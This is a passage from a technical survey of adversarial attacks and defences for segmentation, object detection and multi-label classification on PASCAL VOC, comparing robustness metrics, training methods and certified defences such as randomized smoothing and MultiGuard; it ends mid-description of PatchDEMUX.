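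Counting these zeros makes the score extremely sensitive to stray pixels. Suppose a network segments a bird and its background almost perfectly, but labels a handful of pixels as each of five other classes. It then scores about 2/7, or 29%, on that image. Wang and colleagues prefer to ignore absent classes, partly because a system that overlooks a car is usually more dangerous than one that mislabels a few pixels as car. Stray pixels still lower the score under their rule, because they are missing from the class they belong to.

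The treatment of absent classes affects image-level mIoU even without an attack. On clean VOC images, a DeepLabv3+ network scored 79.1% when absent classes were ignored and 62.3% when they were counted as zero.

The results of Halmosi and colleagues suggest that they counted the zeros. The next table compares the scores of the PIR-AT ConvNeXt-T network with those of two others. The last row gives calculated scores for the program that always chooses background, and its image-wise score is a rough estimate.

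| Network and attack at 8/255 | Pixel accuracy | mIoU by class | mIoU by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT, no attack | 92.8% | 72.1% | 74.1% |
| PIR-AT, one of the weakest attacks | 92.4% | 69.1% | 20.0% |
| PIR-AT, all ten attacks | 71.8% | 32.8% | 13.2% |
| SegPGD, all adversarial, all ten attacks | 46.2% | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| Always background | 74% | 3.5% | about 30% |

The weak attack in the second row lowered pixel accuracy by only 0.4 points but cut the image-wise mIoU by 54 points, to 20%. Classes that were never in the picture must have contributed to this drop, because erased objects alone could not have lowered the score that far. Wang and colleagues count an average of 2.4 classes per VOC image, including background, so even if every object class in every image had scored zero, the nearly intact background would have kept the average at roughly 35%.

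Small patches wrongly labelled as classes absent from the image may therefore account for most of the fall from 74.1% to 13.2%. By this measure, the PIR-AT model is no better than a PSPNet that recognises 9% of object pixels under attack, and both do worse than a program that ignores the image. The image-wise score is useful as a warning that something is wrong in most pictures, but it is a poor measure of how many small objects the attacks erased.

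The claim of size bias could still be true. The pictures of vanished birds support it, and the scores that favour PIR-AT (pooled mIoU and accuracy on object pixels) can't refute it because both depend mainly on large objects. Small objects are also difficult without an attack. Wang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary networks on PASCAL Context, which labels VOC photographs in more detail. The networks scored 46% to 60% when each class was averaged over its images, but all 15 scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class. Separate scores for small, medium and large objects would settle the question, but neither Croce and colleagues nor Halmosi and colleagues report them.

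The evidence for real progress on large regions is much firmer. At 8/255, DDC-AT classified no object pixels correctly, the fully adversarial PSPNets fewer than one in ten, and PIR-AT more than half. PIR-AT's result would help someone who needs to know roughly where a bus is, but there is no good evidence that it would help someone find a distant pedestrian under attack.

This judgement also depends on the budget. Halmosi and colleagues concluded that the best-known models "cannot be considered significantly robust", but they tested only at 8/255, twice the budget used in PIR-AT training. At 4/255 the pooled mIoU was still 64.9%, and nobody has published an image-wise score for that budget.

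### Differences in resizing and cropping

Scores for the same network differ between papers partly because researchers prepare the images differently. Croce and colleagues stretched or squeezed each VOC photograph to 512×512 pixels and attacked only the central 473×473. The crop discards about 15% of the area, and probably a larger share of the background, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

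Halmosi and colleagues kept each photograph's proportions and attacked the whole image. They describe the scaling inconsistently, setting the longer side to 512 pixels in the main text but the shorter side in the supplement. For a 500×375 photograph, the supplement's version gives about 1.8 times as many pixels as the main text's.

The papers on DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT used overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where tiles overlapped, which improves the result. On clean images they also averaged in the prediction for a mirrored copy. Mirroring raises the clean score but not the robust one, so the attack appears to do slightly more damage than it did.

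These choices can change a clean score by several points. DDC-AT's PSPNet had a clean mIoU of about 76% in its original paper and 67.5% in the re-evaluation, while the PIR-AT ConvNeXt-T network's score dropped from 75.2% to 72.1%. Halmosi and colleagues could reproduce the published values when they copied the original procedures. Differences of this size don't affect whether a network's score falls to zero, but they make it unwise to rank networks from different papers when their scores are only a few points apart.

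### EroSeg-AT

New defences still appear with much weaker tests than these. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed an attack called EroSeg and a training method that uses it, EroSeg-AT. They argue that a segmentation network can use surrounding context to correct a disturbed pixel, so an attack should begin with the pixels that are easiest to change and spread from there.

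EroSeg first targets pixels that the network labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8. At step t the threshold is

τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

which is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack soon includes almost every correct pixel. It also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. TsallisPGD works in the opposite order, starting with the most confident pixels and moving to less confident ones. Both papers report better results than SegPGD and CosPGD, but they have not been compared with each other under the same conditions.

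Song and colleagues tested their trained networks at 8/255 against PGD with 10 and 20 steps and a version of an older attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW). The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabv3 on VOC, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 65.8 | 52.6 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 71.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

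EroSeg-AT did best under all three attacks, and it lost less clean mIoU than PGD training did. But its robust score fell by 13 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, so 20 steps were not enough to show how low the score could go. DDC-AT's score also dropped steeply between 10 and 20 steps, and stronger attacks reduced it to zero.

The training objective is another reason for doubt. It is a weighted sum of the loss on clean images and the loss on adversarial ones, which is similar to training on half-clean batches, and every network trained on such batches that Halmosi and colleagues tested collapsed. It is unknown whether a weighted sum has the same effect.

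Song and colleagues did not test their trained networks against SegPGD, CosPGD or EroSeg itself, although their paper shows EroSeg reducing ordinary networks to below 3% mIoU in ten steps. They also did not run SEA or the ten-attack set, or compare their networks with PIR-AT. Their results support the modest claim that EroSeg is a slightly better training attack than PGD when the test is a short PGD attack. The results do not show that the networks would keep any of their mIoU under the attacks that PIR-AT has withstood.

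## Object detectors tested on PASCAL VOC

Researchers have tested fewer defences on VOC for object detectors than for segmentation networks, and researchers who did not design these defences have rarely attacked them. The detector studies mainly provide evidence about the task and the metric, mAP. Three of them also used MS-COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, which gives some evidence about image content.

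### What an attacker can do to a detector

An attacker can make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel one or misplace its box. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) shows several of these errors in one ordinary detector at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The detector missed a horse and a person, assigned a dining table to the wrong class, and reported a chair where there was none.

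Mislabelling a box or shifting it too far lowers the mAP in two ways, because the box counts as a false detection and the real object counts as missed. Sliding a box that exactly matches the object sideways by a fraction s of its width gives an IoU of (1 − s)/(1 + s), so a shift of one third lowers the IoU to the 50% limit, where the box counts as wrong.

Detectors learn from a loss with two parts:

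L = L_cls + L_loc

The classification loss, L_cls, measures how wrong the class probabilities are, and the localisation loss, L_loc, measures how far the predicted boxes are from the true ones. An attacker can choose the kind of error by changing the "correct answer" in this loss. Chow and co-workers did so in a set of attacks called TOG, which otherwise work like PGD. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, describe the versions they used:

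| Attack | What each step does |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | Raises the loss for the true objects |
| Vanishing | Lowers the loss for an empty list of objects |
| Fabrication | Raises the loss for an empty list of objects |
| Mislabelling | Lowers the loss for the true boxes with wrong classes |

The mislabelling attack assigned each object the network's second most likely class. An attacker who wants only to shift boxes can raise L_loc and ignore L_cls.

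### Conflicting gradients

Zhang and Wang examined the two losses separately. They used SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), which predicts all its boxes in one pass. Its backbone feeds two output branches, one for classes and one for box coordinates. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes boxes that overlap a more confident one.

A one-step attack that raised the classification loss, L_cls, also made the boxes less accurate, and one that raised the localization loss, L_loc, also caused classification errors. Both outputs are computed from the features of a shared backbone, so a perturbation that disrupts those features affects both. This also explains why DAG, which uses only a classification loss, works on detectors.

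The gradients of the two losses nevertheless differed in size and often in sign. If the gradient for one colour value is +3 for L_cls and −4 for L_loc, the sum is −1, so FGSM on the total loss lowers that value. This makes the boxes worse but the classification better. Zhang and Wang argued that such conflicts weaken ordinary adversarial training for detectors.

Their alternative, MTD (for multi-task domain), never adds the two gradients when it makes a training example. For each image, it

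1. picks a random starting point within the budget,
2. takes one FGSM step that raises L_cls and, from the same point, another that raises L_loc,
3. keeps whichever altered image has the higher total loss, and
4. updates the network's weights on that image.

They trained on about 16,000 images from the 2007 and 2012 editions of VOC combined and tested on the 4,952 images of the 2007 test set, whose labels are public. All images were 300×300 pixels and all networks started from random weights. The table gives mAP (%) at 8/255. RAP is an older attack that combines both kinds of loss.

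| Training | Clean | DAG | RAP | Attack on L_loc | Attack on L_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial, L_cls only | 46.7 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Adversarial, L_loc only | 51.9 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| Adversarial, total loss | 38.7 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 27.2 | 18.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 31.9 | 29.1 |

MTD scored higher than training on the total loss in every column, with a lead of nearly 11 points under the classification attack. But it reduced clean mAP by a third.

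Besides the conflict between gradients, a milder training attack may partly explain MTD's lead. In the example above, lowering the colour value is still the step that raises the total loss most, at least to first order, so training on the total loss should use a stronger attack than MTD does. The network trained on the total loss scored 38.7% on clean images, which suggests that it had trouble learning from the attacked images.

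Some scores were higher under attack than on clean images. The network trained on the total loss had a higher mAP under RAP, and MTD scored 49.1% to 49.5% under attacks transferred from other detectors, compared with 48.0% on clean images. Every training image carried a perturbation, which probably made these networks slightly less suited to clean images. The higher scores also mean that RAP and the transferred attacks were weak tests.

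The attacks on L_cls and L_loc were more demanding. They used the defended network's own gradients, and adversarial training adds no separate component that an adaptive attack would need to account for. The robust scores also stayed fairly stable as the number of PGD steps increased, although one-step training had failed against multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But each column shows a single attack, and keeping the most damaging perturbation for each image, as SEA does for segmentation, would probably have lowered the scores further.

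### RobustDet and robust backbones

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, identified the main conflict as one between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones. Their detector, RobustDet, adds a small network that estimates whether an image is clean or adversarial. The detector uses this estimate to blend several sets of convolution filters, so it processes the two kinds of image differently. It is also trained to keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the clean image.

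Dong, Wei and Lin tested RobustDet on VOC and MS-COCO. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet had a higher mAP than MTD on both clean and attacked images, and a higher mAP than a later form of adversarial training that accounts for object classes. Even in the best case, attacks lowered RobustDet's mAP by about 20 points.

An adaptive attack on RobustDet would try to raise the detection loss while also making the altered image look clean to the component that recognises adversarial images, so that RobustDet applies the wrong filters. A high score under an attack that targets only the detection loss is weaker evidence of robustness than a high score under an adaptive attack.

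In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), Li, Chen and Hu concluded from their experiments that existing defences for detectors "give a false sense of security". They found that an adversarially trained backbone was essential, and proposed starting with one and fine-tuning the whole detector on adversarial examples. This gave much better robustness than earlier methods without changing the detector's structure.

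PIR-AT uses the same idea for segmentation. The finding also points to a weakness in Zhang and Wang's VOC experiments, whose backbones were not pretrained at all. Their networks had to learn visual features, object detection and robustness to attacks at the same time, from only 16,000 training images.

### LipSSD

A defence can also limit how strongly a network reacts to any change in its input. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, did this for SSD by constraining its Lipschitz constant. A network g has Lipschitz constant K, for Euclidean distance, if K is the smallest number for which

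‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

holds for every image x and perturbation δ. With K = 1, the output can never move further than the input did. For a chain of layers, K is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a network made entirely of layers with a constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1.

The constant of a convolutional or fully connected layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, known as its largest singular value. Limiting only this value lets the layer shrink other inputs. If one direction shrinks by half in each of ten layers, about a thousandth of the signal is left, and the gradient for training shrinks as much. LipSSD therefore pushes all the singular values of a layer's weight matrix M towards 1 by repeating

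M ← (3/2)·M − (1/2)·M·Mᵀ·M

Each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds.

LipSSD also replaces SSD's ReLU, which discards negative values, with GroupSort, which sorts the values within each small group and keeps them all. Most pooling layers take the Euclidean length of a block of values instead of its maximum. The branch that predicts box coordinates is unconstrained because it is still unclear how well constrained networks can learn to predict continuous quantities. LipSSD therefore has no proof of robustness, only test results, as with the other defences here.

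Lébé and colleagues also built a scaled version, SLipSSD, which multiplies each convolutional layer's outputs by a factor that depends on the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. This raises the Lipschitz constant and improves the clean score. The trade-off between clean score and robustness can be controlled more finely with τ, a parameter in the classification loss that multiplies the logits before cross-entropy is computed. With a small τ, the network must separate the right class from the others by a larger gap to achieve a low loss, so an attacker has to change the logits more.

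These experiments used the same VOC edition, training images and image size as those of Zhang and Wang, but a different perturbation budget. It limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, to 3 or 5, with colour values between 0 and 1. A 300×300 image has 270,000 colour values, so a perturbation of length 3 changes each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255 if it is spread evenly, though the attacker could concentrate it in one part of the image. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 16.3.

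The attacks used 40 steps of PGD on L_cls or L_loc, 100 steps of DAG, or 50 steps of a TOG attack. The table gives mAP in per cent. Lébé and colleagues also trained networks with MTD at a Euclidean budget of 1, to compare the constraint with adversarial training and to combine the two.

| Network | Budget | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | L_loc | L_cls | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
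| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 25.7 |
| SSD | 5 | 78.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SSD with MTD, batch normalisation | 5 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 30.3 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 33.3 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
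| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 | 31.9 | 13.2 | 20.3 |

LipSSD kept between 29% and 92% of its clean mAP at a budget of 3, depending on the attack, so testing only mislabelling would have made it look almost immune.

SLipSSD and the MTD network without batch normalisation have nearly the same clean score, which makes them easy to compare. At a budget of 5, the MTD network did far better under every attack. The constraint alone therefore does not replace adversarial training, at least in the scaled version. Combining the two improved results against four of the six attacks but slightly worsened them against the attacks on L_cls and L_loc, the losses that MTD attacks during training.

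Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of images. The MTD network without it scored 17.5 points higher on clean images than the one with it, and was more robust under every attack. Zhang and Wang used batch normalisation, so their results may understate what MTD can do. The new tests do not show whether their scores at 8/255 would hold under a stronger attack, because the tests used different networks and a different type of budget.

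All these attacks were white-box, and the constraint is part of the network's weights and layers, so the attacks already accounted for the defence. Lébé and colleagues chose each attack's number of steps so that it reached the limit of its perturbation budget. But an attack can reach that limit without finding the most damaging perturbation, and they did not combine attacks.

The constraint's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. LipSSD's clean mAP was 22 points below ordinary SSD's on VOC, but only 3 points below on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, and 0.3 points below on LARD, a set of simulated runway images. Testing only on KITTI and LARD would have made this effect look small. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on data like VOC. The constraint also rules out ordinary pretrained weights, and the lack of pretraining could matter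 more on VOC.

### Hadamard-coded outputs

Görnhardt and colleagues tried to detect attacks rather than withstand them. The usual training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They replaced it with a codeword from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two columns differ in exactly half their places. The codeword's length must be a power of two and at least the number of classes, so it is at least 32 for VOC's twenty classes plus "no object". Any two codewords of length 32 differ in 16 places.

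The network predicts each place in the codeword separately, so its answers can contradict one another. With four classes, the codewords could be

- A: (+1, +1, +1, +1)
- B: (+1, −1, +1, −1)
- C: (+1, +1, −1, −1)
- D: (+1, −1, −1, +1)

The decoder multiplies an output place by place with each codeword, adds up the products and divides by four. An output equal to B scores 0, 1, 0 and 0, which is a valid set of probabilities. If an attack flips the third place, the output becomes (+1, −1, −1, −1) and the scores are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which are not valid because a probability can't be negative. The decoder then moves the scores to the nearest valid set, 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The sum of the four absolute changes, here 1, measures the inconsistency.

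Uncertain predictions are often inconsistent even on clean images. The best version of the method for object detection therefore learns, from clean images only, how much inconsistency to expect at each confidence level. It flags any image that departs too far from this pattern.

The experiments used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. For VOC, it was again trained on the combined 2007 and 2012 training sets and tested on the 2007 test set. The TOG attacks took ten steps, at strengths from 0.25 to 16, measured as the typical change per colour value.

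Görnhardt and colleagues measured attack detection by AuROC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Across all attack strengths, their method reached about 94% for untargeted, fabrication and mislabelling attacks but only 71% for vanishing attacks. On all attacks and two kinds of random noise combined, it scored 74.4%, compared with 61.2% for the best method based on a standard network's confidence.

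Even the 71% figure overstates how well the method detects vanishing attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, it caught only 1.7% of these attacks. The method looks for contradictions in the predictions for objects, but a successful vanishing attack makes the network confident that there are no objects. Designers of self-driving cars would also worry about this attack most.

The coded outputs did not make the object detector itself robust. Its average precision was close to zero under every TOG attack at strengths of 4 or more. Alarms for the other three attacks were almost perfect at those strengths, so the system could often detect that an image had been altered but could not identify the objects in it. At the weakest strength, 0.25, the alarms' AuROC was below 80% for fabrication and mislabelling and 54% for vanishing.

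None of these attacks was adaptive. They changed the detector's output without trying to avoid the alarm by keeping the inconsistency low. Every decoding step has a usable gradient, so an attacker could add the inconsistency to the loss and reduce it while fooling the detector. Carlini and Wagner used combined objectives like this to defeat earlier detectors of adversarial examples. Until someone tests such an attack on this method, the results show only how well it catches attackers who don't know about it.

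### From VOC to MS-COCO

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* shows how far detector research has moved away from VOC. Its detection half, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors but found only two trained on VOC, a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet. It tested these two on clean images and on images with ordinary defects such as blur and fog, but its tests with adversarial attacks used MS-COCO.

Those tests ran up to 20 steps of PGD, with or without a random start, at 8/255. The paper found no clear link between a detector's clean score and its robustness. A few recent designs with large backbones did well on both, but larger models were only moderately more robust overall. The researchers chose general-purpose attacks to treat every design alike, and acknowledge that these may miss weaknesses specific to detectors.

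The paper's segmentation results are another reason to be cautious about rankings from 20-step attacks. Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than other segmentation networks under 20-step PGD. In a 40-step attack at 2/255, it fell to 0.35% mIoU on ADE20K, while SegFormer kept 3.8%. The paper concludes that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) also leaves out VOC. It uses MS-COCO and KITTI to attack DETR, a transformer-based detector. The paper's own attack, like the work on SSD, has separate terms for classes and boxes, and applies them to DETR's intermediate layers as well as its output.

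In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on MS-COCO to resist printed patches and patterned clothing that hide a person from detection. They started from an adversarially trained backbone and combined strong perturbations in small areas with faint ones over the whole image. They computed the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in the same pass, which kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training. They tested the trained detectors with adaptive attacks.

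VOC's 2007 test set has 4,952 images, almost as many as the 5,000 in MS-COCO's validation set, so its size is not a good reason to abandon VOC. VOC does have less training data, about 16,000 images against 115,000, and fewer classes, 20 against 80. The smaller training set is a drawback for adversarial training, which needs a lot of data. Developers now release most new detectors with MS-COCO weights, so a researcher who wants to test a recent design on VOC usually has to train it first.

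VOC and MS-COCO can also lead to different conclusions about a defence. On VOC, the Hadamard-based alarm beat the best standard method by 13 AuROC points. With the same kind of detector on MS-COCO, it scored 64.2% and the standard method 62.5%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. Görnhardt and colleagues found alarms even less reliable on ADE20K, which they attribute partly to its 150 classes and varied scenes.

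MTD's results on MS-COCO were less consistent. Under RAP at 8/255, its SSD with a VGG backbone kept 94% of its clean mAP on VOC but only 59% on MS-COCO, where it fell from 27.8% to 16.5%. Both tests used 300×300 images, so image size does not explain the difference. Five other combinations of detector and backbone kept 87% to 91% on MS-COCO, so the dataset alone does not explain it either. All six had low clean scores, between 18% and 28%, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary SSD.

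VOC 2007 is still useful for comparing a new defence with older ones, and for LipSSD it was a harder test than KITTI or LARD. But testing a detector only on VOC is no longer enough, because the dataset has few classes and few ready-made modern detectors are available for it. The alarm's large lead on VOC also nearly disappeared on MS-COCO.

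## Images with several labels, and defences that come with a proof

Classification is the VOC task closest to CIFAR-10, because the network labels the whole photograph and draws no boxes or outlines. But one photograph may contain a person, a dog and a chair, so the network predicts whether each of twenty classes is present instead of choosing one. Tests on this task can help show how image content and the number of labels affect robustness, without the pixel-by-pixel predictions that segmentation requires. Few defences that come with a proof have been tested on VOC, but some of those protect multi-label classifiers.

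### Attacks on chosen labels

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who removes the label "cat" has to replace it with another. On VOC, an attacker can remove "person", add "sheep", or do both, without changing the other labels. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spammer who wants a filter to treat an image as harmless but still file it under scenery, so that it reaches people who like scenery.

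They split the labels into a set A that the attacker wants to flip and a set B that must stay the same. Their most economical attack looks for a perturbation r that minimises

‖r‖ + λ · (sum of the violations in A and B)

A label adds nothing to the sum once its predicted probability is on the side of 0.5 that the attacker wants. The attack tries ten values of the weight λ, with up to 1,000 steps for each.

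Song and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network with ordinary training and an mAP of 92% to 93%. They used only photographs for which the network was right about all twenty classes. The table gives the results, with the size of the perturbation as the typical change per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Goal | Dataset | Typical change | Chosen labels that did not flip | Other labels that flipped |
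|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one label, add one | VOC 2007 | 2.4 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Remove one label, add one | VOC 2012 | 2.4 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Remove "person" | VOC 2007 | 1.6 | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Add "sheep" | VOC 2007 | 1.9 | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Flip all twenty labels | VOC 2007 | 9.2 | 55.1% | – |
| Flip all twenty labels | VOC 2012 | 10.0 | 5.2% | – |

Changing one or two labels took a faint perturbation and rarely affected the others. Flipping all twenty, so that the network reports every absent class and misses every present one, took a perturbation about four times as large. On VOC 2007, this attack still left more than half of the labels unchanged. It is unclear why the results differ so much, since VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 have the same classes and the networks had the same design.

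One-step FGSM left over 90% of the chosen labels unchanged in both editions, even with changes of 6 to 10 steps, probably because a single gradient step can't meet twenty conditions at once.

The economical attack stops as soon as a label crosses 0.5, so many of the images it produces are barely misclassified. Another attack by Song and colleagues tries to rank the removed label below all the others. It removed the label "person" from all 100 test photographs without changing any other label, but the typical change was 5.2 steps. Saving the altered images as JPEG files undid much of the effect of both attacks. Neither attack accounted for compression, though, and adaptive attacks, which do, removed nearly all of JPEG's apparent benefit for segmentation networks.

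### Labels that fall together

An attacker may also want to flip as many labels as possible. Yang, Han and Zhang (2021) argue in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* that this is easier when labels are correlated. If a network has learned that chairs and dining tables appear together, it will use similar features for both, so a perturbation that hides one tends to hide the other. Learning such correlations improves accuracy on clean images but makes the network less robust.

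Their defence adds a penalty to the training loss. For each label, it takes the gradient of the network's score and divides it by a measure of how confidently correct the network is on that label. It then finds the set of labels whose scaled gradients have the longest sum. Two gradients of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way but only 1.41 if they are at right angles, so the penalty discourages the network from linking its scores for different labels.

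On VOC 2012 they measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over all labels pooled. An undefended network's score fell from 0.83 on clean images to 0.49 under attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, and to 0.20 with a budget of 1. The penalty raised the scores under attack to 0.61 and 0.30, the best result of the five training methods they compared. The network still lost most of its score at the larger budget, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

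### How random noise produces a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the output. Exact proofs are infeasible for large networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in the leading network verification competitions, all the segmentation networks have fewer than a million parameters.

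Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The proof applies to this majority vote, not to the network's answer on a single image, and it does not require analysing the network.

Suppose the network answers "dog" on a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a Euclidean distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. If R is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes cannot change. In the worst case the boundary between "dog" and the other answers is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Even then, the share of votes for "dog" is still

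Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share to 61% but no further, so "dog" still wins.

The certified radius is the distance at which the runner-up could draw level. *Position* (2025), a paper which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the usual formula:

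r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's. If p_A = 0.9 and all the other votes go to one rival, r = 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, so the winner's share falls.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the tester estimates p_A from a sample. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the true p_A might still be slightly below 1. If the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of error, p_A can be taken as at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The proof is therefore statistical, with a risk of error that the tester chooses.

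### Twenty labels or 187,500 pixels

If each pixel of a 500×375 photograph had its own certificate with a 0.1% risk of error, about 190 of the 187,500 could be wrong. To keep the risk for the whole image at 0.1%, the tester can divide that risk equally among the outputs, which lowers every p_A. The table shows the resulting radius at σ = 0.5 for an output on which all noisy copies agree.

| Outputs to certify | 100 noisy copies | 1,000 noisy copies |
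|---|---|---|
| 1 (CIFAR-10) | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 20 (VOC classification) | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 187,500 (VOC segmentation) | 0.47 | 1.04 |

Dividing the risk among twenty labels reduces the radius only slightly. For segmentation, it reduces the radius by more than a third with 100 copies, and running a large segmentation network 1,000 times per photograph is slow. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give this accumulation of risk as the reason probabilistic proofs have mostly been limited to classification.

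Some pixels are also less stable than others. At the edge of an object, the predictions for noisy copies of the image may split almost evenly between "dog" and "background", which gives a certified radius near zero. A guarantee for the whole segmentation would be no stronger than the one for its least stable pixel.

Fischer and co-workers addressed both problems in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). Their method, SegCertify, uses a threshold τ of at least 0.5. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the rule, a pixel gets its most common class if that class's share exceeds τ, and no answer otherwise. Every pixel with an answer then has a radius of at least σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. SegCertify also replaces the equal division of risk with a less wasteful statistical procedure.

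It certified up to 88% of pixels as correct on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of about 0.6, but only up to 55% on PASCAL Context, which uses VOC photographs, with an mIoU of about 0.2. The task and the defence were the same, so the gap again suggests that varied photographs with many classes are harder to protect than street scenes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces the number of unanswered pixels by certifying a broader class where the exact one is unstable.

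### MultiGuard

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies a minimum number, e, of correct labels for multi-label classification, because a guarantee that all labels stay the same would often fail over one doubtful object. The network predicts its k′ most likely labels for each noisy copy of the photograph, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels predicted most often. For any perturbation within radius R, at least e of the photograph's true labels will be among those k.

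The proof is by contradiction. If fewer than e true labels were in the list of k, the list would contain at least k − e + 1 false labels, each ranked above the e-th strongest true label. The method rules this out when the lowest share this true label could have under attack exceeds the highest share the false label in position k − e + 1 could have.

Suppose a photograph shows a person and a dog, with k = 3, k′ = 1 and R = σ = 0.5. The network names "person" on 50% of the noisy copies, "dog" on 45%, "chair" on 3% and "sofa" on 1%. An attack could lower "dog" to 13% and raise "chair" to 19%, but the list has three places, so "sofa" would also have to overtake "dog" to push it off. "Sofa" can reach only 9%, so both true labels stay on the list and e = 2.

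Jia and colleagues improved on this by considering labels together, since hiding two objects is harder than hiding one. Suppose two true labels each have a 30% share. An attack could lower either one to 6%, but their combined share of 60% can only fall to 23%, so one of the two must keep at least 11%.

They tested the method on 500 photographs from VOC 2007 with k = 3, k′ = 1, σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies and a risk of 0.1% per photograph. The table gives the guaranteed scores at a radius of 0.5.

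| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-label method, applied to each label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint step | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The whole improvement came from the joint step. The precision looks worse than it is because the classifier always returns three labels, so a photograph with one true label can't score above 33%. A precision of 31.3% means an average of about 0.94 true labels per photograph were safe.

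### PatchDEMUX

A printed sticker is a different kind of attack, which covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies multi-label classifiers against one patch that covers about 2% of the image, anywhere in the image. On the network's 384×384-pixel input, a square patch of this size is 54 pixels wide.

PatchDEMUX treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with an existing method called PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks, here 36, arranged so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. It classifies the image in up to two rounds:

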